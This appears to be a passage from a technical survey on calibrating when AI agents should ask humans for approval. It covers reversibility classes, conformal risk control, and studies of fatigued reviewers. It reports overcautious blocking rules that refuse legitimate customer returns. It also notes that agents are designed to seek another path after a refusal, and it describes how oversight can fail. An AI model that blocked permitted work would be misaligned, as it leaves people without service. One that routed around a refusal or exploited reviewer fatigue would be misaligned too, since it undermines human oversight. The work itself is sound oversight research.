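Whether an action can be undone is an obvious basis for classes. CASEL used it to decide which checks were available, but it can also decide which budget applies. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five reversibility classes, with a suggested policy for each. The office examples here are illustrations:

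| Class | Meaning | Office example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Search the document store | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Edit a private file with a saved earlier version | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Order supplies that can go back for a fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Change who can open the archive | Ask each time |
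| R4 | Irreversible | Email a contract to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action is R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's account can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Anything sent to outsiders is R4, because they may read it before it can be deleted. A tool the software doesn't recognise is also R4.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. A particular call can be given a lower class than its tool when the call's arguments match a narrow, safe form.

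#### How reliable the labels are

Nobody has yet measured the accuracy of these labels against an independent standard. In the closest test, one of the two authors reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings suggested by an AI. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. Waghmare and Sufi say this 50.7% match does not estimate accuracy, because some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or be able to undo it, and some of the suggested ratings contained errors.

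The disagreement still matters for deciding when an agent should ask. The reviewer assessed all 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable (R1), but put only two of all the tools reviewed in that class. R1 is the last class in which an agent may act before asking, so an operator who relied on the registry would often skip a question that the reviewer thought necessary.

The protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels can't replace Waghmare and Sufi's registry. They could compare the two for 481 tools. The labels gave a different class for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would ask.

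Their experiments on recovery show why you often can't tell a tool's class from its name. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but also erased any edits made since. A documented way of undoing a Git commit lost part of the record when a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

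### Rules that always ask

The simplest use of these classes is a fixed rule with no calibration. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule for an agent that browses the web and runs code. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before an "always" action, such as uploading a file, and takes a "never" action, such as scrolling, without asking. For a "maybe" action, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether a person should approve.

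Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Several wanted approvals for payments, emails or subscriptions, but six thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. A calibrated threshold would suit the "maybe" group, where the system now relies on a model's judgment with no measured error rate.

Fixed rules can produce many questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often the agent would have asked under different rules. Under their rule, it would have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs. Under a rule that requires a question before any action that writes data, it would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes in their rule saved no interruptions overall. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished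 without a question.

Their rule did catch more attacks. In the 29 attacked runs where they could identify the harmful action, it would have asked about that action every time, while the simpler rule would have asked in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a web page visit as a possible leak of data the agent had already read.

Refusing outright lowers performance even more than asking. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that blocks any change it cannot find a good enough way to undo, using simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three domains. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B.

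The retail actions that the rule blocked most were returns and exchanges, which customers often legitimately want. It is also unclear whether the analysis of reversibility produced the gains. On airline tasks with Qwen3-8B, a version that recognised almost no ways to undo an action improved reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests.

### Zero budget or a small positive one

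A zero budget for a class of actions means the agent must always ask before taking one. No threshold can pass conformal risk control at α = 0, because 1/(n_r + 1) is always positive. The operator therefore needs no calibration data for the class, only a reliable way to recognise which actions belong to it. Harm can still occur if the reviewer approves a bad action.

In practice, the calibrated rule stops short of the limit that Rahman and colleagues describe for a shrinking budget, where the rule blocks everything the detector flags. When the budget equals the floor, the threshold sits just below the lowest-scoring harmful case, so no harmful action in the records would have been executed. But if scores don't tie and harmful cases exist, the next action still has a 1 in n_r + 1 chance of being harmful and scoring below every harmful case in the records. With any smaller budget, the agent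 has to ask every time.

A small positive budget can let the agent ask fewer questions. Suppose a question costs q and a mistake costs c. A budget of α allows up to α·c of expected harm per proposed action and saves at most q, so the operator can be sure of a net saving only if α is below q/c. For a budget that small, the class needs more than c/q − 1 past cases.

| Class | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a question | Budget must be below | Past cases needed |
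|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing shared files | $200 | $5 | 2.5% | More than 39 |
| Paying new suppliers | $10,000 | $5 | 0.05% | More than 1,999 |

At 100 new-supplier payments a month, the second row takes more than 20 months even if none of them goes wrong. A positive budget might save money sooner if the score is good, but the guarantee can't establish that. Asking every time is usually better for irreversible actions that are rare and expensive, while calibration is more useful for frequent, moderately harmful ones.

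### Several risks at once

An agent can also fail in several ways on the same action, such as losing money, exposing private data or interrupting someone for no reason, and an operator may want a limit on each. Learn then test computes a p-value for each risk at each candidate setting, and a setting passes only if the largest of its p-values is small enough.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the largest p-value is a valid p-value. If a setting breaks one of the budgets, the p-value for that budget is at or below u with probability at most u. The largest p-value can't be smaller, so it is at or below u no more often. This holds even if the risks depend on each other, so the operator doesn't have to divide δ among them.

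A budget of α for one class of cases can serve as one of the risks. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues give each case in the class its ordinary loss and every other case a loss of α. The average loss over all cases is then at most α exactly when the average loss within the class is at most α.

#### An example with harm and interruptions

Suppose the office wants at most 1% of proposed actions to be harmful and executed, and at most 10% to be harmless actions that interrupt the bookkeeper. It has the same 999 past actions, of which 30 were harmful, and three candidate thresholds:

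| Threshold | Harmful actions executed | Needless questions | p-value for harm | p-value for interruptions | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 121 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Middle | 3 | 73 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Loose | 7 | 37 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |

With δ = 0.05 and a Bonferroni correction for three candidates, a threshold passes if its largest p-value is at most 0.017. Only the middle threshold does. If the office also limited the exposure of private data, the table would have another column of p-values, and the middle threshold would have to meet the same cutoff there.

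Fixed sequence testing from strict to loose would have failed here. With the strict threshold, the agent asks too many needless questions, so testing would stop at the first step and never reach the middle threshold. When one risk rises with the threshold and another falls, going from most to least cautious is no longer a good testing order.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' two-risk test has a similar structure. A classifier could reject an image as unfamiliar or return a set of possible labels. They allowed it to reject at most 5% of familiar images and to leave out the right label for at most 1% of the images it accepted. With 8,000 calibration images, it met both limits at the stated confidence and still rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection.

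### Narrowing the candidates with Pareto testing

Pareto testing learns the order from a separate part of the calibration set, after discarding every setting that another one beats on every measure. In the office, it would discard a different prompt that led to 5 harmful actions and 90 needless questions, because the middle threshold does better on both. It would keep all three thresholds in the table, because those with fewer harmful actions have more needless questions.

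With several risks, the procedure tests settings in order of their largest p-value, starting with the lowest. If the separate data looked like the table, the middle threshold would come first and the strict one last. Among the settings that pass, the operator can choose the one that does best on a goal that has no set limit, such as minimizing computation.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested this on 6,480 settings of BERT, a small language model, which could skip parts of its computation. They limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst-affected category, and looked for the setting that used the least computation. When the limit on average loss was tight, it determined the result. As they relaxed it, the 15% limit on the worst category determined the result instead, and average loss stayed well below its limit. Pareto testing found settings that used less computation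 than those found by the other valid methods they tried.

The method is less attractive with few candidates, because splitting the data leaves fewer cases for testing. With 500 of the office's 999 cases left, a 1% harm budget allows one executed harmful action instead of four. A Bonferroni correction on all the data is probably better for three thresholds, but it becomes severe for thousands of combinations of prompts, models and thresholds, which makes the split more worthwhile.

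#### Thresholds in order of priority

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers the special case where a system applies several checks in a fixed order and the first check that fails decides what happens. Its method doesn't require testing each combination. The office could first send actions that involve private data to a privacy officer, then send risky payments to the bookkeeper, and let the agent execute the rest.

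Each budget limits the average work required by one kind of intervention. The method picks the lowest first threshold that keeps the privacy officer's work within budget, then the lowest second threshold that keeps the bookkeeper's work within budget. Lower thresholds mean more checking, so these choices use the available review time to reduce the harm from unchecked actions. A correction, similar to the allowance for one unseen case, keeps the average work for each kind of intervention within its budget. Under further conditions, it leaves only a share of order 1/n of the budget unused.

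Pareto testing doesn't help in this case. Lowering any threshold increases one loss and reduces another, so no combination of thresholds beats another on every loss, and the first stage discards nothing. Joshi and colleagues argue that this makes learn then test too cautious, because it has to correct for so many combinations. In their experiment on language-model replies with three limits, the ordered method controlled the risks and had a lower remaining loss than the alternatives. However, the method's guarantee covers expected losses and doesn't hold with a stated confidence for a single calibration set.

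### When no setting meets both budgets

Suppose the bookkeeper is busier and the office lowers the interruption budget from 10% to 5%. The agent now asks too many needless questions at the strict and middle thresholds, and the loose one still fails the test for harm. No setting passes, so learn then test returns nothing.

If the only limit were on harm, the operator could fall back on always asking. Here, that would still meet the harm budget, but the agent would interrupt someone needlessly for 97% of proposed actions, which would break the limit on interruptions. Until the office finds a better solution, it has to decide which limit it is willing to break.

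At the loose threshold, the measured rates were 0.7% for executed harmful actions and 3.7% for needless questions. Both are within their budgets of 1% and 5%, so the problem may simply be that the office has too little data. If the rates stayed the same, about 5,000 cases would be enough to pass the test for harm.

If the office instead wanted at most 3% needless questions, all three thresholds would exceed that limit in the data, and an even looser threshold would allow more harm. More cases of the same kind would probably not help. The office would need a score that separates harmful actions from harmless ones more clearly, an agent that makes fewer mistakes, or a larger budget. If it tries several pairs of budgets on the same data, it should divide δ among them, because each pair gives an unsafe setting another chance to pass by luck.

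## Tasks of many steps, changing conditions and fallible reviewers

Most of the budgets so far apply to single actions, but people usually give an agent whole tasks. If each action has a 1% chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful actions in a task of 50 is 0.5. This holds however the actions depend on each other, because expected values add up.

The share of tasks that contain any harm depends on how the mistakes cluster. In 100 such tasks, 50 actions are harmful on average:

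| How the mistakes fall | Tasks with at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| All 50 in a single task | 1% |
| Independently of each other | 39.5% |
| Never two in the same task | 50% |

A 1% budget per action permits all three patterns. An operator who wants at most 1% of tasks to contain harm, and doesn't know how mistakes cluster, would need a budget of 0.02% per action. (CASEL's ledger tried to limit harm per task by adding up estimates, and failed partly because the estimates were too low.)

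### Treating a whole task as one case

The operator can calibrate on whole tasks rather than single actions. The loss for each task can be either 1 if the agent executes any harmful action and 0 otherwise, or the total harm from its mistakes. Actions within a task can then depend on each other in any way, as long as past tasks are exchangeable with the next one. The minimum of 99 calibration cases for a 1% risk budget becomes 99 whole tasks.

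Counting each step of a task as a separate case can badly overstate the evidence. Suppose every task has 50 steps, and an agent misunderstands 5% of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, so 5% of its actions are harmful. An operator with 20 past tasks has 1,000 actions to test. There is a 36% chance that the agent misunderstood none of the 20 tasks. All 1,000 actions are then harmless and the agent passes the binomial test for a 1% budget, an error that should happen at most 5% of the time.

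A loss for the whole task can also include harm that no single step would cause alone. Exporting a customer list and emailing a file may each be routine, but emailing the exported list is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about approvals, where the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to complete runs of an agent that retrieves documents, calls tools and writes an answer. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into

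s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T).

The run's score s is high if one step looks very risky or many steps look slightly risky. For example, fifty steps with a score of 0.02 each give s = 0.64. The system accepts the run if s is at most the threshold τ, and otherwise retrieves again, abstains or asks a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed.

Their most realistic test used passages from SQuAD, a public question-answering dataset, and simple deterministic tools in place of a commercial language model. In the second half of the test, retrieval became harder and more tasks needed a tool. The target was a loss of at most 8%:

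| What the rule scores | Accepted failures, share of all tasks | Tasks with an intervention | Failure rate among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% | 81% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% | – | – |
| Whole run, adjusted for the change | 5.5% | 86.4% | 40% |

The last column follows from the other two. The full method met its target largely by accepting few runs, but 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. In most of the paper's simulations, the fixed threshold on whole runs did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit there came from scoring every step.

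A decision at the end of a run comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment. Opoku and Banahene therefore add an alarm that accumulates evidence after each step and can stop the run early. Its guarantee limits false alarms when the agent is working acceptably, but not how often a dangerous run continues without an alarm.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues similarly calibrate the combined answer of several debating models instead of each model separately. With a 5% error target, their system held back 81.9% of the cases where the models had agreed on a wrong answer.

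### When asking changes what happens next

Calibrating on old records assumes that a different threshold would have left the records unchanged. This is true if the only decision comes after the agent has finished, but not if the agent asks along the way. If the bookkeeper stops a deletion at step 3, the agent may never reach the step 4 in the log. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal.

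Asking can change the path an agent takes through the rest of a task, and the new path can be worse, so asking more often can lead to more harm. The loss is then no longer monotone in the threshold, and conformal risk control loses its guarantee. Learn then test remains valid if the operator reruns each calibration task from the start with every candidate threshold.

The robot study by Liu and colleagues, whose system is called R2-VLA, did this with ten thresholds. For each one, they reset the simulated robot to the start of every calibration task, ran the task to the end and counted failures. They used the binomial test with a Bonferroni correction at δ = 0.05, then chose the passing threshold that asked least often. The tests covered three robot models and four sets of tasks, with these average results:

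| Robot model | Success without asking | Success with random asking | Success with R2-VLA | Steps at which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Random asking used the same number of questions as R2-VLA, so the difference comes from asking at better moments. The success rate met the target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set, and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other.

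But the final success rates are lower than the calibration test should have required. With an 80% target and 200 calibration tasks, a threshold passes only if at most 25 tasks fail, which means a success rate of at least 87.5%. On the three task sets with this target, success in the final evaluation was between 78.9% and 83.2%. If the calibration used one run for each of its 200 demonstrations, the calibration tasks were probably easier than the evaluation tasks.

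The "expert" was also a trained model, and its training data included the demonstrations set aside for evaluation. A person who had never seen the task might help less.

The threshold also determines which outcomes the operator sees. Recalibration can justify asking more often, but it can justify asking less often only if someone also judges at least a random sample of the actions the agent referred to a person.

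### Conformal Policy Control: starting from a safe agent

Running every new version of an agent to see how much harm it does may be too dangerous. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an older version, known to be safe enough, to limit how far the new version's behaviour can depart from the old one's.

Suppose that for one kind of invoice, the old agent pays 10% of the time and drafts a payment for approval 90% of the time, while the new agent pays 60% of the time and drafts 40% of the time. The method caps the probability of each action at β times its probability under the old agent, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 2, the cap on paying is 20%. Drafting stays at 40%, since its cap is 180%. After rescaling, the agent pays 33% of the time and drafts 67% of the time.

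If 3% of payments are harmful and drafts are harmless, the expected harm is 0.3% for the old agent, 1% with β = 2 and 1.8% for the new agent. The operator can estimate this without running the new agent, by weighting each old case according to how much more or less likely the adjusted agent is than the old one to take the same action.

The method starts with a small β, which reproduces the old agent, and raises it until the weighted average loss, plus an allowance for the next case, would exceed α. The loss need not be monotone. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

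α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one case replaces another in the calibration data. With α = 1% and B = 1, an ε of just 1% nearly doubles the bound, to 1.99%. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for loose budgets than for tight ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if the kinds of request stay the same. The operator must be able to compute the probability of each action under both versions. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

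An agent that always asks is safe, but it can't serve as the old version here. It has never acted, so its records contain no executed actions to reweight, and any multiple of its zero probability of acting is still zero. The operator needs an earlier agent that sometimes acted and did acceptably little harm.

None of the three main experiments involved an agent deciding when to ask. The first tested a related threshold method for losses that are not monotone. The method removed doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers and kept the share of false claims at or below every target. It retained at least as many true claims as learn then test did, though learn then test offers a stronger guarantee.

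In the second experiment, a learning system chose which data points to collect from three datasets. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target, and prediction error was sometimes lower than with the unrestricted system.

The third used a small language model to propose sequences in a simulated biological design problem. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. With a risk budget above 60%, the system found slightly better sequences than it did without control because it wasted fewer trials. A budget that high makes sense when a failure only wastes a trial, but not when it loses a payment.

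### How much a change in conditions can cost

A guarantee based on last quarter's cases can fail if this quarter's cases are different. The risk can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the total probability that has moved from some cases to others. To derive this, let p(z) be the old probability of a case z, q(z) the new one, and L(z) its loss at the chosen threshold, between 0 and 1. The change in risk is the sum of (q(z) − p(z))·L(z) over all cases. The sum is largest, and equals the total variation distance, when L is 1 wherever the probability has risen and 0 wherever it has fallen.

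The new risk is therefore at most α plus the total variation distance, or α plus B times that distance for losses up to B. Suppose payments rise from 10% to 15% of the office agent's actions and nothing else changes. The distance is then 0.05, so a guarantee of 1% weakens to 6%. With losses of up to $10,000, a guarantee of an expected loss of at most $5 per action weakens to $505.

The actual increase is usually much smaller, because the bound assumes that all the additional payments go wrong. But the distance can be large for long tasks. If each of 50 independent steps shifts by 0.01, the distance between old and new tasks can reach 0.395.

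#### Reweighting past cases

If the operator knows how the mix of cases has changed, past cases can stand in for new ones after reweighting. Each past case gets the weight w = q/p, and the threshold passes if

w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + w_new·B ≤ α(w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new).

This restores the guarantee of conformal risk control if the ratios are exactly right and the chance of harm in each kind of case has not changed.

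Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the office has 1,000 past actions, of which 100 were payments, and expects payments to make up half of future actions. Each old payment gets a weight of 5 and every other action a weight of 0.56. The effective sample size, by a common measure, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to 360. The smallest possible budget for a new payment rises from about 0.1% to 0.5%, because its unseen loss also gets a weight of 5.

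In practice the ratios are estimates, a case that the original paper on conformal risk control left open. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove a bound for it, provided that separate data supply the estimates. With a chosen confidence, the risk exceeds α by at most B times the sum of three terms:

- The error in the weights, multiplied by how much the expected loss varies between kinds of case.
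- The change in how harmful otherwise identical cases are.
- A sampling error that shrinks with more calibration data.

The first term is small if either factor is small, so poor weights matter little when all kinds of cases are about equally risky. The second term is more worrying. If fraudsters start altering bank details on invoices from regular suppliers, the invoices may look the same to the software even though more of them are harmful. Lou and Luo note that no amount of data without outcomes can reveal this change.

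When conditions change, more old data can even make things worse. In their experiments, a method that ignored the change missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because the extra data reduced the uncertainty in an estimate that was still wrong.

#### Recalibrating on fresh cases

The surest remedy is to recalibrate on new outcomes, whether the agent or its surroundings have changed. R2-VLA stores the expert's corrections and consults them later, which changes how the robot acts even though the model stays the same. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrated on new runs after each update. As corrections accumulated, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often.

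Dividing δ equally among the calibration rounds keeps the overall confidence at 1 − δ or higher. With δ = 0.05 and a 1% budget, an office that recalibrates every month for a year then needs 546 harmless cases each month to approve a threshold, instead of the 299 needed for a single calibration. This still assumes that conditions don't change between calibrations.

### Online updates and long-run averages

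Online risk control adjusts the threshold after every action instead of assuming that old cases resemble new ones. With a step size g, the update is

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + g(α − Lₜ).

A loss lowers the threshold, and an action without loss raises it slightly. Adding up T updates and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (τ₁ − τ_T₊₁)/(gT).

If scores are never negative, the agent always asks when τ is below zero. Its loss is then zero, so τ rises again. If losses are also at most 1, τ can't fall below −g, and the average loss is therefore at most α + (τ₁ + g)/(gT). This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses.

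But the guarantee takes time to become useful. With α = 1%, τ₁ = 0.5 and g = 0.05, it allows up to 12 harmful actions among the first 100, and the limit on the average falls to 2% only after 1,100 actions. If the second action empties the company account, later caution lowers the average but doesn't recover the money.

The update also raises the threshold until something goes wrong. In this example, each harmless action raises it by 0.0005 and each harmful one lowers it by 0.0495, so a long quiet period makes the agent increasingly willing to act without asking. Outcomes may also arrive late. If the office takes six weeks to discover a fraud, the agent makes payments under an outdated threshold in the meantime.

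Conformal decision theory uses such updates to adjust a decision rule directly, without first building prediction sets. It assumes that some setting is safe, such as always asking, and also limits the average loss over a long run. It suits frequent decisions with small, quickly visible losses better than rare, irreversible ones.

Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, used online updates for a system that chooses between a cheap language model's answer, a stronger model's answer and another round of work. The system cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-saving methods at the same reliability target. With their settings, the worst-case error in long-run coverage shrinks roughly as T^−0.4, where T is the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions reduce it by a factor of about six. They also recalibrated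 the finished system on held-out data so its guarantee didn't depend on the online updates having settled.

### When the reviewer approves a harmful action

All the executed-harm budgets leave out the harm that a reviewer approves. Let γ again be the share of harm that review misses, μ the share of proposed actions that are harmful, and h the executed-harm rate. The total rate of harm is

h + γ(μ − h).

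In the office example, 3% of proposals are harmful and the budget is 1%. If the bookkeeper misses 40% of the harmful proposals the agent asks about, the total let through is 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.8%. Asking every time would still let through 1.2%, so no threshold can bring the total down to 1%.

A miss rate of 40% is realistic in at least one setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw permission prompts for actions that went beyond what they had asked an agent to do. With ordinary prompts, they approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. When their own written rules determined which actions led to a prompt, they approved 66.8%. The rules also changed which actions participants saw, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

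Outside the laboratory, many people stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

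*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working, rather than from growing trust. An operator therefore shouldn't take a high approval rate as evidence that the agent's proposals are safe.

#### More questions can mean more harm

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling, not experiments on people, that too many requests can make oversight worse. A reviewer may read five requests carefully but approve the three-hundredth without thinking.

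Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions when checking 100 actions but 50% when checking 700:

| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions executed without asking | Harmful actions approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest scores | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 700 with the highest scores | 1 | 14.5 | 15.5 |

A calibration that counts only unreviewed actions would favour the second row, even though its total harm is twice as high. Once the calibration includes reviewer errors, the loss is no longer monotone in the threshold.

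The operator can use learn then test on the agent and its reviewers together, but each threshold needs its own trial with real reviewers. Reviewers tire, so their decisions depend on how many they have already made, and the independent cases are whole shifts or reviewers rather than single actions.

### READY: testing the agent and reviewer together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate an agent together with the people who review its work. If the agent handles a share u of cases alone and gets a fraction *a* of them right, and review gives the right result in a fraction r of the remaining cases, the reliability of the whole system is

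u·a + (1 − u)·r.

One study tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence. The study used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, with a safety margin of five percentage points, and the other half to test whether the fixed threshold met the reliability target. A system qualified at a 76% target only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability was at least 76%.

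No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time, and calculated how low this figure could be before each system failed to qualify:

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Lower limit on reliability | Review success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
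| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify if reviewers succeeded 88% of the time instead of 90%. Even perfect reviewers would not help GLM-5.2 enough, because they would see only 10.9% of cases.

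No system was more reliable on the cases it kept than the 90% assumed for reviewers, so no threshold could raise the total above 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to review.

Assuming a constant success rate for reviewers is probably optimistic, because agents tend to send them the hard cases. Chatrath and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' success rate and using the lower confidence limit. They could test many thresholds on the same saved runs because review came after the agent had finished.

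### Errors in the records of harm

The calibration data can be wrong as well. If the person who labels past actions misses a fraction m of the harm at every threshold, limiting the recorded risk to α only limits the true risk to α/(1 − m). More records with the same fault don't help. With a 1% budget, the effects of several errors are:

| Error in the records | True executed-harm rate can reach | Effect on asking |
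|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% of harmful actions at random | 1.25% | Too little |
| Misses 6 of 30 harmful actions in 1,000, all with low scores | 1.6% | Too little |
| Treats approvals as proof of safety when reviewers approve 40% of harmful actions | 1.67% | Too little |
| Marks 2% of harmless actions as harmful | 1% | Too much: the agent can act on at most about half |

The labeller misses the same number of actions in both rows, but the second row is worse because its misses are among the low-scoring actions, which the agent executes. Such misses can easily occur if the same language model produces both the score and the labels, since it may overlook the same mistakes twice. Opoku and Banahene warn that when the measure of risk is poor, their method will reliably control the wrong quantity.

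Errors in the recorded consequence c have a similar effect. If the records contain only half the harm from each mistake, the true expected harm can be twice the budget. Even estimates of c that are right on average can bias the bound if the same estimate enters both the score and the recorded loss. Suppose every wrong payment really costs $1,000, but the software estimates $500 for half of the payments and $1,500 for the rest. The agent executes mainly the payments with the low estimate, and the records contain a $500 loss for each mistake among them. The true harm can then be twice the budget, unless the records contain actual costs instead of estimates.
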